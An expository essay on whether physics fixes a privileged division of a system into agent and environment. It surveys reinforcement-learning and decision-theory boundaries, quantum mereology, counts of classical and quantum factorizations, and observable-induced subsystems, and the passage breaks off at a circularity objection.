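# Is there a privileged way to divide a physical system into agent and environment?

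## Why a division into agent and environment needs a justification

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Animals and people are the usual examples, along with companies, chess programs and, on broad definitions, thermostats. Biology, economics, philosophy and artificial intelligence all have theories of how agents behave or ought to behave. Most of these theories start by dividing the world into an agent and its environment, which is everything else, with signals passing between the two. A physical theory of the whole system specifies only a space of possible states and a law for how the state changes. Mathematically, that space can be divided into two parts in many ways. Applying a theory of agents to a physical system therefore requires a reason for treating one of those divisions as the one between the agent and its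 environment.

### The boundary as an assumption

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, has the most explicit version of the two-box picture. At each time step the agent receives a description of the environment's state and selects an action. One step later it receives a reward and a new state, and the cycle repeats. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this loop as the central picture of the field. When the state includes everything about the past that matters for the future, the loop is a Markov decision process, and a single function p(s′, r | s, a) describes the environment completely by giving the probability of reaching state s′ with reward r after action a in state s.

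Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's rule for where the agent stops can be applied only once someone has identified the agent and its actions. Their rule, given in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook (2018), is that whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore fall outside the agent, as do a person's muscles and skeleton. The computation of the reward also falls outside, even when it happens inside the body, because it defines the agent's task. Sutton and Barto more or less accept that the rule depends on a prior choice, since on their account the boundary follows once somebody has selected the states, actions and rewards. In an exercise, they describe a driver's actions as movements of the pedals and wheel, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go. They ask students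 whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these descriptions or whether the choice is free.

Decision theory makes the same assumption in a different notation. It represents a decision as a table whose rows are the acts open to the agent and whose columns are states of the world beyond the agent's control, a convention that Johanna Thoma traces to Leonard Savage's work of 1954. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* says that "the agent decides the row, the world decides the column". It also gives an example of what happens when the line is in the wrong place. A man who must drive home from a party is deciding whether to drink. He uses "accident" and "no accident" as his two columns and gives drinking the values −100 and 1, against −101 and 0 for staying sober. Drinking has the higher value in both columns, so it seems he should drink. But drinking makes an accident more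 likely, so "accident" should not be a column. Someone using the theory can diagnose this mistake only if they already know what the man influences.

The formalism also doesn't mark either box as the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a rule that maps the history of signals to probabilities for the next action, and an environment as a rule that maps the history to probabilities for the next observation. If we swap the set of actions with the set of observations, every agent becomes an environment and vice versa.

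For an agent inside the world it acts on, the position of the boundary can also affect which choice is rational. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast someone playing a video game, who interacts with it only through a screen and a controller, with a robot made of the same material as its surroundings. The gamer resembles AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist because it acts on the world from outside, and nothing that happens in the world can overwrite its policy. The robot lacks this protection and has no well-defined input and output channels. If a second robot runs the same source code and has had the same experiences, Demski and Garrabrant point out, whether the first should reason as if its decision controls both robots or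 only one depends on where one draws the line around "yourself". Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, criticize their field for having a canonical model of environments but not of agents, and list the agent–environment boundary among the questions that a model of agents could help clarify.

### States, parts and wholes

Two light switches are enough to introduce some vocabulary for the physical side of the problem. A classical state is a full specification of how a system is at one moment. One switch has two states, 0 and 1, and two switches have four, 00, 01, 10 and 11. The state space of the pair is the product of the two smaller state spaces, because a state for the left switch and a state for the right switch together determine the state of the pair. Writing a state space as a product in this way is called a factorization, and the same four states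 have another one. One variable records the position of the left switch, and the other is 0 if the switches agree and 1 if they differ. Any combination of values is possible, and the two values together determine the state of the pair. Unlike a switch, agreement is not an object that can be screwed to a wall, but the list of four states does not contain that information.

The smallest quantum system, the qubit, also has states |0⟩ and |1⟩. Every superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ is a state too, where α and β are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. A measurement that distinguishes 0 from 1 yields 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². A qubit's states are vectors in a two-dimensional Hilbert space, which is a complex vector space with an inner product. The vectors |0⟩ and |1⟩ form a basis because they are perpendicular and every vector in the space is a combination of them. Infinitely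 many other pairs also form a basis, such as |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. A unitary transformation is a linear map that preserves all inner products, as a rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it carries one such basis into another.

An isolated quantum system also changes unitarily over time, and the operator that generates this change is the Hamiltonian. Applying the Hamiltonian to certain states, called energy eigenstates, just multiplies them by a number. These numbers are the system's possible energies, and the list of them is the spectrum. Changing the basis changes the table of numbers that represents the Hamiltonian, but not its spectrum.

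Two qubits combine by the tensor product, the quantum counterpart of pairing up the states of two switches. The result is a four-dimensional Hilbert space with the basis |00⟩, |01⟩, |10⟩, |11⟩. If the first qubit is in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ and the second in |0⟩, the pair is in the state α|00⟩ + β|10⟩. Now apply a "controlled-not", a unitary operation that flips the second qubit when the first is 1. The outcome is α|00⟩ + β|11⟩. Unless α or β is zero, this state is entangled, meaning that no state of the first qubit and state of the second together amount to it. (For an unentangled state, the coefficients of |00⟩ and |11⟩ have the same product as those of |01⟩ and |10⟩. Here the one product is αβ and the other is 0.)

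Yet the trick with the switches works here as well. One factor can carry the value of the first qubit and the other whether the two qubits agree. Since they agree in both |00⟩ and |11⟩, the state α|00⟩ + β|11⟩ becomes α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ in one factor and "agree" in the other, with no entanglement. Interaction depends on the factorization in the same way. Suppose two non-interacting qubits have values a and b and contribute energies 2a and b. The total energy is 2a + b, with possible values 0, 1, 2 and 3. If c is 0 when the qubits agree and 1 when they differ, the same energy is 3a + c − 2ac. The last term involves both a and c, so the new factors interact even though the qubits do not.

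To build a whole from known parts, we routinely take the tensor product of their Hilbert spaces, add up their Hamiltonians, and add a term for their interaction. *Quantum Mereology* (Carroll and Singh, 2020) considers the reverse problem. Suppose we are given a four-dimensional Hilbert space and a Hamiltonian, with no qubits specified. A suitable one-to-one map from the space onto a product of two smaller spaces defines a factorization, and applying a unitary transformation before the map generally defines a different one. Some of these transformations only rotate each factor internally, which changes nothing of substance, but most mix the factors, so there are infinitely many distinct factorizations. We have very little information for choosing among them. Without a factorization, the only preferred basis consists of the energy eigenstates, so we have only a list of energies and perhaps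 the components of an initial state. Carroll and Singh remark that physicists beg such questions in nearly all applications. When two particles arrive in the laboratory, for example, the parts seem obvious.

### Zurek's question

Decoherence theory, which the physicist Wojciech Zurek helped to develop, cannot leave the matter there. It explains why large objects never seem to be in superpositions. Its simplest model has a system qubit, an apparatus qubit that measures it, and an environment qubit that interacts with the apparatus. The measurement produces α|00⟩ + β|11⟩, as above, and contact with the environment turns this into α|000⟩ + β|111⟩. Anyone who has no access to the environment qubit, and so averages over it, gets 00 with probability |α|² and 11 with probability |β|², like the statistics of a coin that has landed but that nobody has looked at. Apparatus states that this process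 does not disturb are called pointer states, and they behave much like classical states.

Every step of that calculation uses the labels "system", "apparatus" and "environment". Zurek (1998), in *Decoherence, Einselection, and the Existential Interpretation*, listed how to define systems as an open problem. The quantum measurement problem and its solution by decoherence both assume a universe that already consists of systems, and it is "far from clear how one can define systems" from only the Hilbert space of everything and its Hamiltonian. The problem is most pressing for the many-worlds interpretation, in which the state vector and its evolution are all there is. On that view, worlds branch when a system in superposition becomes entangled with its environment. But entanglement depends on how the Hilbert space is factorized into subsystems, and Carroll and Singh note that this factorization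 is not among the theory's basic postulates.

Fields (2018), in *Hilbert-space factorization is a limited and expensive information-processing resource*, connects Zurek's question with a puzzle from the physicist Max Tegmark about whether to determine the state or the factorization first. One can work out the pointer states from a factorization, but finding a good factorization seems to require the state. Tegmark's example is a clock. A sensible factorization gives the region containing the clock its own factor, and that would be a different region if the clock were elsewhere. The Hamiltonian alone does not specify where the clock is, but a method that also uses the state may have to change the factorization whenever the clock moves.

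### The movable cut

John von Neumann discussed an older form of the question, about observers, in his 1932 treatise on quantum mechanics. He considered someone reading a thermometer. One can count the thermometer as part of the observer, or treat it as part of the observed system and follow the light from the mercury to the retina, or continue into the brain. At some point one has to stop and say that the observer perceives the result. Von Neumann called the boundary "arbitrary to a very large extent", in the translation that *Notes in Pure Mathematics & Mathematical Structures in Physics* (2021) reprints. The "observer" need not coincide with a person's body, since it includes the thermometer in one version and excludes the eyes and optic nerve in another.

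Von Neumann proved that the statistics for an observed system S are the same whether a measuring apparatus M and an observer O together measure S, or O measures S and M together. In *Between Myth and History*, Laudisa (2025) argues that the boundary, or cut, is therefore a matter of convention, whereas if the statistics had differed, physicists would have needed to discover where it truly lies. Werner Heisenberg similarly held, in a 1934 passage reproduced in Neumaier (2019), *Foundations of quantum physics III. Measurement*, that the position of the cut makes no difference to how one formulates the laws of nature. *The quantum-to-classical transition* (2008) explains that Heisenberg nevertheless allowed the cut to move as far as one likes only toward the observer, not toward the atom. Neumaier doubts that a cut is necessary, because all measurements take place inside the solar system and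 a compulsory cut would forbid anyone to treat the solar system as a quantum system.

Von Neumann assumed the division into S, M and O and showed that regrouping them doesn't change the predictions. His argument therefore doesn't answer Zurek's question of where S, M and O come from.

### What "privileged" can mean

Calling a division privileged may mean that the physics alone fixes it, so that anyone who knew the state space and the dynamics, and perhaps the state, would arrive at the same division, whatever their interests or equipment. A weaker claim is that the division depends on what a particular observer can measure and control, so two observers with different instruments may rightly divide the same world differently. Accounts of the cut between quantum and classical already differ on this point. *Testing quantum theory with thought experiments* (2021) distinguishes a version in which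 the cut is the same for all agents from one in which each agent chooses where to place it, as long as the agent stays on the classical side. A division may also be privileged only in being the best by some stated criterion. Carroll and Singh look for the most useful factorization, meaning one whose parts behave almost classically. Given that criterion, the Hamiltonian determines which factorizations qualify, if any, and they find that a generic Hamiltonian has none.

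The criterion-based claim is easily mistaken for the claim about physics alone, because once a criterion is chosen, only calculation remains. The dispute is then about which criterion to choose. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether something is an agent depends on a reference frame, a set of choices that includes the boundary, and that these choices are arbitrary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then belong to the observer's perspective rather than being an objective feature of the system. Frame-dependence alone does not imply this, since velocity also depends on a frame and is not a matter of taste. However, physicists have an exact rule for converting velocities between frames, and there is no such rule for agency yet because Abel and colleagues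 do not define their frames mathematically.

People who discuss "the" boundary also tend to conflate three choices that can vary separately. The first is which elementary parts to divide the system into, such as two switches, or one switch and an agreement variable. The second is which of those parts to group together as the agent. In Niels Bohr's example, which Abel and colleagues repeat, a person wields a stick that may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. The third is which variables to use to describe each side. One can describe a qubit by 0 and 1 or by + and −, and the temperature of a vat by raw or filtered sensor readings, without moving the boundary. Splitting Hilbert space into just two factors, system and environment, fixes both the parts and the grouping at once, which may be why those two choices are so hard to distinguish. When there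 are many factors, the choices are separate. A proof that some Hamiltonian singles out a particular set of a thousand qubits would leave open which of the thousand belong to the agent.

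## How many ways a state space can be factored

A claim that physics selects one factorization is stronger the more alternatives it rules out. For a small classical system, one can list all the alternatives.

### Four states and three pairs of bits

In the two-switch example, a is the position of the left light switch, b is the position of the right, and c = a XOR b is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. Besides {a, b} and {a, c}, the pair {b, c} is a factorization, because a = b XOR c. There are no other factorizations into two bits, because each bit must split the four states into two pairs, and a, b and c are the only three ways to do that.

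Suppose that at each step a stays the same and b becomes a XOR b, which is the classical version of the controlled-NOT operation.

| State (a, b) | c | Next state (a, b) | Next c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 00 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 01 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

In the factorization {a, b}, a controls b, which flips whenever a is 1, and nothing ever changes a. In {a, c}, a controls c in the same way. In {b, c}, the two bits exchange values at every step, because the new value of b is the old value of c, and the new value of c is a XOR (a XOR b), which is the old value of b. The rule that takes each state to the next is the same in every case, but the relationship between agent and environment depends on the factorization. If a is the agent and b is its environment, the agent acts on its environment and is never affected by it. Influence runs equally in both directions if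 b is the agent and c is the environment.

### Finite factored sets

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) builds a theory on this kind of example. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's method for inferring causes from statistics begins with a list of variables. If the list is wrong, for example because a doctor has misidentified a symptom, the method has no step for correcting it. Garrabrant therefore starts from a bare set of states and treats a variable as a partition, meaning a way of sorting the states into groups that do not overlap. The bit a, for example, sorts them into {00, 01} and {10, 11}. A factorization is a set of partitions, each with at least two groups, such that picking one group from each partition always leaves exactly one state in common. The pair {a, b} is a factorization, but the triple {a, b, c} is not, because no state has all three bits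 equal to 1.

By this definition, a set of four states has four factorizations, which are the three pairs of bits and a trivial one with a single factor that distinguishes every state. A set with a prime number of states has only the trivial one, since the sizes of the factors must multiply to the number of states. For composite numbers the count rises quickly, and Garrabrant's table lists 61 factorizations for six states, 1,681 for eight and about 4.5 × 10²¹ for twenty-four.

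Of the 1,681 factorizations of eight states, 840 are into three bits. *Automorphisms of decompositions* (Hannan and Harding, 2013) gives a formula that, for 2ⁿ states and n bits, reduces to (2ⁿ)!/(n! 2ⁿ). There are (2ⁿ)! ways to assign the states to the strings of n bits. Dividing by n! removes differences in the order of the bits, and dividing by 2ⁿ removes differences in which value of each bit is called 0. Hannan and Harding also proved that some permutation of the states turns any of these factorizations into any other. For instance, exchanging the states 10 and 11 turns b into c and leaves a unchanged. The set of states alone therefore gives no reason to prefer one factorization into bits over another.

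Probabilities can give a reason to prefer one factorization. Suppose a is 1 with probability 0.3 and c is 1 with probability 0.2, independently. Then b is 1 with probability 0.38, and a and b are both 1 with probability 0.24. If a and b were independent, that last probability would be 0.3 × 0.38 = 0.114. The bits b and c are not independent either, so {a, c} is the only one of the three factorizations whose factors are statistically independent.

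Garrabrant infers an order among the variables from facts of this kind. He defines the history of a variable as the smallest set of factors that determines it, and says that one variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. In {a, c}, the history of a contains only a and the history of b contains both factors, so a comes before b. The same conclusion holds in every model that reproduces the statistics, including models with hidden factors. Since b and c together determine a, the history of a lies within their combined histories. But a and c are independent, so their histories share no factors, and the history of a must lie within that of b. The history of c must also lie within that of b, by the same argument, and it is not empty because c varies. The history of b is therefore strictly larger than that of a.

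Garrabrant suggests that this order also indicates which concepts are more basic. His example adapts a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, with the number and the colour chosen independently. One could also describe the symbol by whether it is "bleen", meaning either blue and 0 or green and 1. Under this order, number and colour are primitive, and "bleen" is derived from them.

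This works only when the probabilities are uneven. If all four states have probability ¼, any two of a, b and c are independent, and the three factorizations tie. Garrabrant calls the uniform distribution on four states a major obstacle for his framework, because a is independent of b and of c separately but not of the pair. Every reversible rule, including the one in the table, leaves the uniform distribution unchanged, so the dynamics cannot break the tie by shifting the probabilities.

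Even without a tie, the question of which factor is the agent would remain open. Garrabrant had earlier proposed "Cartesian frames", which set out an agent's options against the possible states of its environment. He remarks that a factored set with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame without labels for which factor is the agent and which is the environment. In *Wigner's theorem for an infinite set*, Harding (2016) keeps the factors in order and so counts six decompositions of four states into two bits, whereas ignoring the order gives three. There are also six ways to choose a factorization and then name one of its bits the agent.

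### Oscillators and particles

Classical systems with continuously many states have alternative factorizations too. Suppose two objects of mass 1 slide on a track. A spring of stiffness 1 attaches each object to a wall, and a spring of stiffness 4 joins them to each other. If x₁ and x₂ are their displacements from rest and p₁ and p₂ their momenta, the total energy is

½(p₁² + p₂²) + ½(x₁² + x₂²) + 2(x₁ − x₂)².

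The last term involves both objects, so they interact. Now define x₊ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and x₋ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, with p₊ and p₋ defined in the same way. The sums of squares keep their form, and (x₁ − x₂)² equals 2x₋², so the energy becomes

½(p₊² + x₊²) + ½(p₋² + 9x₋²).

No term now mixes plus and minus, so the formula describes two independent oscillators, called normal modes, one of which swings three times as fast as the other. If someone pulls one object aside and lets go, motion passes back and forth between the two objects, while each mode keeps the energy it started with. A rule that selects parts that do not interact would give the modes, but a person asked to point out the parts would choose the objects, since each mode is a pattern in the motion of both.

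*Locality from the Spectrum* (Cotler, Penington and Ranard, 2017) mentions a case in which the variables stay the same and only their grouping changes. Four particles on a line that interact only on contact can equally well be described as two particles in a plane. The positions of the first two become the horizontal and vertical coordinates of one particle in the plane, and the positions of the other two become the coordinates of the second. The dynamics is the same in both descriptions, but the particles in the plane can interact at a distance. When the first and third particles collide on the line, the two particles in the plane have the same horizontal coordinate but may be any distance apart vertically.

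### Counting tensor product structures

The quantum definition follows the classical one closely. It starts with a unitary map T from the Hilbert space onto a product of smaller spaces H₁ ⊗ H₂ ⊗ … ⊗ Hₙ. This map determines which operators act on a single factor and how entangled a state is. Neither changes if we apply a separate unitary transformation inside each factor or reorder the factors. Cotler and colleagues therefore treat two maps T₁ and T₂ as equivalent when T₁T₂⁻¹ consists only of such changes, and they define a tensor product structure (TPS) as a class of equivalent maps. The unitary transformations inside the factors correspond to swapping the labels 0 and 1 of a classical bit. One can also define a TPS by the observables that belong to each subsystem.

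Kornyak (2021), in *Decomposition of a Quantum System Into Subsystems in Finite Quantum Mechanics*, notes that specifying a factorization requires choosing a way to write the dimension of the space as a product, and then a unitary transformation. There are only finitely many ways to write the dimension as a product. A space of dimension 12 can split as 2 × 6, 3 × 4 or 2 × 2 × 3, and a space of prime dimension cannot split at all. The choice of unitary is continuous, so tensor product structures can't be counted the way factorizations of a finite set can, but we can count how many real numbers it takes to specify one.

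Take n factors of dimension d, so that the whole space has dimension N = dⁿ. A unitary transformation of an N-dimensional space has N² real parameters. One of them is an overall phase, which has no effect on the TPS, and this leaves d²ⁿ − 1. A transformation inside a single factor likewise has d² − 1 parameters, apart from its phase, and there are n factors. These n(d² − 1) parameters do not change the TPS, so we subtract them. Reordering the factors involves only finitely many possibilities and removes no parameters. The number of parameters that distinguish one TPS from another is therefore

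d²ⁿ − 1 − n(d² − 1) = d²ⁿ − nd² + n − 1.

Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, derives the same expression and stresses that it grows exponentially with the number of subsystems. It gives 16 − 8 + 2 − 1 = 9 for two qubits and 64 − 12 + 3 − 1 = 54 for three.

| Number of bits or qubits | Classical factorizations into bits | Parameters of a TPS into qubits |
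|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 840 | 54 |
| 4 | 54,486,432,000 | 243 |

The two columns measure different things. The classical numbers are complete counts, while nine parameters already allow infinitely many TPSs.

Measured by the number of parameters, dividing the system directly into an agent and an environment is hardly less ambiguous than identifying every qubit. For two factors of dimensions d₁ and d₂, the same subtraction leaves (d₁² − 1)(d₂² − 1) parameters. For ten qubits, dividing the space into two halves of five qubits each leaves 1,046,529 parameters, compared with 1,048,545 for identifying every qubit.

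For any two tensor product structures (TPSs) with factors of the same dimensions, some unitary transformation turns one into the other, just as permutations do for finite sets. Cotler and colleagues write that without a Hamiltonian, no TPS is more interesting or meaningful than another.

### A second pair of qubits in the same four dimensions

Zanardi, Lidar and Lloyd, in *Quantum tensor product structures are observable-induced*, give an example that makes the ambiguity concrete. Two qubits have four Bell states, which are perpendicular to one another and together form a basis:

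|Φ⁺⟩ = (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, |Φ⁻⟩ = (|00⟩ − |11⟩)/√2,

|Ψ⁺⟩ = (|01⟩ + |10⟩)/√2, |Ψ⁻⟩ = (|01⟩ − |10⟩)/√2.

All four Bell states are maximally entangled, so any two-outcome measurement on one qubit alone gives each outcome half the time. The name of each Bell state consists of two independent labels, a letter and a sign. Let one new qubit carry the letter, with 0 for Φ and 1 for Ψ, and another carry the sign, with 0 for plus and 1 for minus. For these new qubits, the Bell states are |0⟩|0⟩, |0⟩|1⟩, |1⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩|1⟩, which are product states and have no entanglement.

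Other states go the opposite way. In the original qubits |+⟩|0⟩ is a product, equal to (|00⟩ + |10⟩)/√2. Since |00⟩ = (|Φ⁺⟩ + |Φ⁻⟩)/√2 and |10⟩ = (|Ψ⁺⟩ − |Ψ⁻⟩)/√2, we have

|+⟩|0⟩ = ½(|Φ⁺⟩ + |Φ⁻⟩ + |Ψ⁺⟩ − |Ψ⁻⟩).

In the new qubits, the coefficients of |00⟩, |01⟩, |10⟩ and |11⟩ are ½, ½, ½ and −½. In a product state, the first and last coefficients multiply to the same number as the middle two. Here the results are −¼ and ¼. They differ by ½, the largest difference possible for any state of two qubits, so the state is maximally entangled. Zanardi and colleagues write that the original states |00⟩, |01⟩, |10⟩ and |11⟩ also become entangled under the new labels, but this is a slip. The original |00⟩, for instance, has the definite letter Φ and an equal superposition of the two signs, so it is still a product state.

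Those four states remain products because the Bell labels give the same TPS as the classical pair {a, c}. The letter is Φ when the original qubits agree and Ψ when they differ, so it is the quantum version of c. The sign qubit is the quantum version of a, apart from a change of basis inside the factor, which the definition of a TPS ignores. The pair {b, c} gives a third TPS. In each TPS, a state is a product state if two pairs of its coefficients z₀₀, z₀₁, z₁₀ and z₁₁ in the original basis have equal products. The three conditions correspond to the three ways of splitting the four coefficients into pairs. The table leaves out the common factor 1/√2 in each state.

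| Factorization | Condition for a product | 00 + 11 | 00 + 10 | 00 + 01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | z₀₀z₁₁ = z₀₁z₁₀ | entangled | product | product |
| {a, c} | z₀₀z₁₀ = z₀₁z₁₁ | product | entangled | product |
| {b, c} | z₀₀z₀₁ = z₁₀z₁₁ | product | product | entangled |

Whether an operation can create entanglement also depends on the factorization. Swapping the two original qubits never entangles them. The swap leaves three Bell states unchanged and multiplies |Ψ⁻⟩ by −1, so in the new qubits it reverses only the sign of |1⟩|1⟩, which can turn a product state into a maximally entangled one. Zanardi and colleagues say that which tensor product structure is correct depends on the available measurements and interactions.

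### Why distinct structures always disagree

The disagreement in the table is an instance of a general result. Stoica proves that for any two distinct TPSs, some state is a product in one and entangled in the other. Suppose two TPSs with factors of the same dimensions had exactly the same product states. The map that converts one into the other would then send every product state to a product state. By Westwick's 1967 theorem, such a map can only act on each factor separately and perhaps reorder the factors. The definition of a TPS ignores these changes, so the two TPSs would be the same. The complete set of product states therefore identifies a TPS.

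Stoica concludes that we cannot eliminate the surplus of tensor product structures (TPSs) by declaring different ones physically equivalent, because experiments can detect entanglement. This is right as long as there is some independent way to pick out the state. A bare Hilbert space provides no such way, because a unitary transformation that maps one TPS to another also transforms the states.

### Factorizations without a common refinement

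When two people divide a familiar object differently, they can usually reconcile their divisions. Suppose the object's smallest parts are 1, 2 and 3, and one person groups them as {1} and {2, 3} while another groups them as {1, 2} and {3}. Both groupings can be refined into the three separate parts or coarsened into the undivided whole. The groupings of a fixed list of parts always form what mathematicians call a lattice, which means that any two of them have a coarsest common refinement and a finest common coarsening.

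Pasqualini and Fortin, in *Towards a Tensor Product Structure-Grounded Mereology*, argue that the tensor product structures (TPSs) of a Hilbert space do not form a lattice. Their example is a system of three qubits, A, B and C. An entangling transformation of B and C defines two new qubits, D and E, within the same four-dimensional factor. The TPSs {A, B, C} and {A, D, E} have a common coarsening, which consists of A and that factor. They have no common refinement, because a qubit has dimension 2 and cannot be divided further. If the transformation mixes all three qubits, the only common coarsening is, in general, the undivided system.

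Pasqualini and Fortin direct this argument against the philosophers Calosi and Tarozzi, who held that quantum subsystems obey the classical theory of parts and wholes, in which a thing's parts fix its identity. Pasqualini and Fortin allow that something like the classical theory may hold within a family of compatible TPSs, such as all the groupings of A, B and C, but they deny that it holds for the collection of all TPSs, which they compare to many separate lattices joined only at the top.

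They also present this as a difference between quantum and classical physics, arguing that a change of classical coordinates merely redescribes a fixed product. The four-state example counts against that. The factorizations {a, b} and {b, c} have no common refinement either, since a bit is as indivisible as a qubit. Harding describes the decompositions of a four-state set in much the same terms that Pasqualini and Fortin use for Hilbert space, as small Boolean algebras glued together at the top and bottom. Each algebra is an ordinary logic of parts for one pair of bits. Classical and quantum parts both form a lattice once someone has supplied the list of smallest parts. Only in the quantum case do the alternatives form a continuum and differ in which states count as entangled.

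The lack of a common refinement limits how people can resolve a disagreement about an agent's boundary. If one person counts a stick as part of its user and another does not, they can agree on a finer list of parts, such as the hand and the stick, and argue about which to include. No such list exists if one person's agent is the bit a in {a, b} and another's is the bit c in {b, c}.

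## Subsystems defined by what can be measured and controlled

Two people may factor the same state space differently because they can do different things to it. Someone standing at the two light switches can flip either one, and so can separately control a, the position of the left switch, and b, the position of the right. Someone in the next room has two buttons, one that flips both switches and one that flips only the right switch. The first button changes a but not c, which records whether the switches agree, and the second changes c but not a. The person with the buttons can therefore control a and c separately.

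Paolo Zanardi, in *Virtual Quantum Subsystems* (2001), turned this observation into a definition. A quantum system consists of the subsystems that somebody can measure and control separately, and without further physical assumptions no partition "has an ontologically superior status". Zanardi calls the subsystems in all the possible factorizations virtual. One factorization becomes actual only when we specify which observables are available. That can depend on the energy supply, since some degrees of freedom stay frozen until an experimenter has enough energy to excite them. This is why physicists treat an atom as elementary in some experiments and as a collection of electrons and nucleons in others.

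### How observables fix a factorization

The operators that somebody can measure or apply, together with everything obtained by adding and multiplying them, form an algebra. In a pair of qubits, for example, one algebra contains all the operators that act on the first qubit and leave the second alone, and another does the same for the second. These two algebras satisfy three conditions, which Carral, Garay and Vidotto (2023), in *On the tensorial structure of general covariant quantum systems*, state as follows:

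- Operators from different algebras commute, meaning that the order in which we apply them makes no difference.
- The algebras have nothing in common except multiples of the identity, the operator that changes nothing.
- Together, the algebras generate every operator on the space.

Zanardi and colleagues proved the converse for finite dimensions: algebras that satisfy these conditions induce a TPS, with one factor for each algebra. The condition that the algebras share only multiples of the identity follows from the other two. An operator in both algebras commutes with both, and so with every operator, because together they generate all of them. Only multiples of the identity commute with every operator. Zanardi and colleagues add the physical requirement that somebody can actually measure and control the observables in each algebra.

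Harshman and Ranade (2011), in *Observables Can Be Tailored to Make Any Pure State Entangled (or Not)*, give a proof by counting operators. Any algebra A of this kind divides the space into blocks. Block i is a product of a space of dimension kᵢ, on which A contains every operator, and a space of dimension lᵢ, on which A does nothing. Operators that commute with A can act only on the second space in each block, so A and any algebra that commutes with it generate at most Σ(kᵢlᵢ)² independent operators. The whole space has dimension Σkᵢlᵢ, so it has (Σkᵢlᵢ)² independent operators. If the two algebras generate all of them, these totals must be equal, and because every kᵢlᵢ is positive, that requires a single block. The space is then a product of a k-dimensional factor and an l-dimensional one. The second algebra must contain every operator on the l-dimensional factor, or the two algebras would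 generate too few operators.

### Two qubits in three electrons

Zanardi and colleagues had in mind a quantum computer design in which each qubit is the spin of an electron held in a tiny trap called a quantum dot. Controlling one spin at a time is very difficult. It is easier to tune the exchange interaction between two electrons, which depends only on the relative orientation of their spins, or to apply a magnetic field to the whole device, which turns all the spins together.

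Three such spins have an eight-dimensional state space. The field treats all the electrons alike, and the exchange interactions have no preferred direction, so the two kinds of control commute. In four of the eight dimensions the total spin is as large as possible, and exchange has no effect except to multiply the state by a number. The other four dimensions are a product of two qubits, one of which responds only to the field and the other only to exchange. With the field's qubit held fixed, the two basis states of the exchange qubit are

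|s⟩ = (|010⟩ − |100⟩)/√2 and |t⟩ = (2|001⟩ − |010⟩ − |100⟩)/√6.

Swapping the first two electrons reverses the sign of |s⟩ and leaves |t⟩ unchanged. Swapping the last two electrons turns |s⟩ into ½|s⟩ + (√3/2)|t⟩. An engineer can put this qubit into any state by tuning exchange interactions, which generate such swaps. Both qubits are patterns in the spins of all three electrons rather than individual electrons.

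If the engineer gains control of individual spins and stops using the other controls, the subsystems become the three electrons. Zanardi and colleagues call such a change "TPS morphing". They also note that useful computing requires at least one operation that entangles the two qubits. Combining it with the operations on each qubit makes every unitary transformation available, including the ones that act on the parts of any other TPS, so accessibility no longer singles out one TPS. They answer that the "natural" TPS is the one that the directly accessible observables induce, and that the others are visible only by composing elementary operations. Which TPS is preferred then depends on which operations count as elementary.

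### Tailoring the observables to a state

The mathematical conditions leave the choice of factorization almost completely open. Harshman and Ranade proved that for any known pure state, and any way of writing the dimension of the space as a product of two numbers, there are algebras that meet the conditions and give the state any degree of entanglement that factors of those sizes allow. The proof starts with a model space that already has the factors, and a state in it with the desired entanglement. Some unitary transformation maps the known state to this one, because any two pure states in spaces of equal dimension are related by a unitary. Its inverse carries the model's observables back to the original space.

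Consider the four lowest energy levels of an oscillator, |0⟩, |1⟩, |2⟩ and |3⟩, which nobody would ordinarily regard as two qubits. We can nevertheless assign them two-qubit labels:

|00⟩′ = (|0⟩ + |3⟩)/√2, |01⟩′ = |1⟩, |10⟩′ = |2⟩, |11⟩′ = (|0⟩ − |3⟩)/√2.

The ground state |0⟩ is now (|00⟩′ + |11⟩′)/√2, which is maximally entangled. Something similar happens naturally in a hydrogen atom. Harshman and Ranade note that its energy eigenstates have no entanglement between the atom's overall position and the relative position of its two particles, but a great deal between the electron and the proton.

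The result does not extend to mixed states, which are probabilistic mixtures of pure ones. Pozzana (2012) shows in *The entanglement or separability of mixed quantum states* that every mixed state is unentangled in at least one factorization, but that some are unentangled in all of them. The simplest example is an equal mixture of all the states in a basis, which every unitary transformation leaves unchanged.

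Harshman (2018), in *Symmetry, Structure, and Emergent Subsystems*, points out that we can check the mathematical conditions from inside a model, whereas accessibility is a physical fact from outside it. Entanglement is completely relative to the choice of subsystems only for someone with complete control, so limits on what people can do narrow that choice. This raises the question of whose limits they are.

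### The circularity objection

As an account of what an agent is, Zanardi's proposal appears to go in a circle:

1. To say which part of a system is the agent, we need a factorization of the system.
2. According to the proposal, the accessible observables determine the factorization.
3. An observable is accessible only to something that can measure or control it, such as an experimenter or a robot.
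4. What a robot can measure or control depends on which part of the system the robot is and how it interacts with the rest.
5. We therefore need to have identified the robot before we can obtain the factorization that was supposed to identify it.

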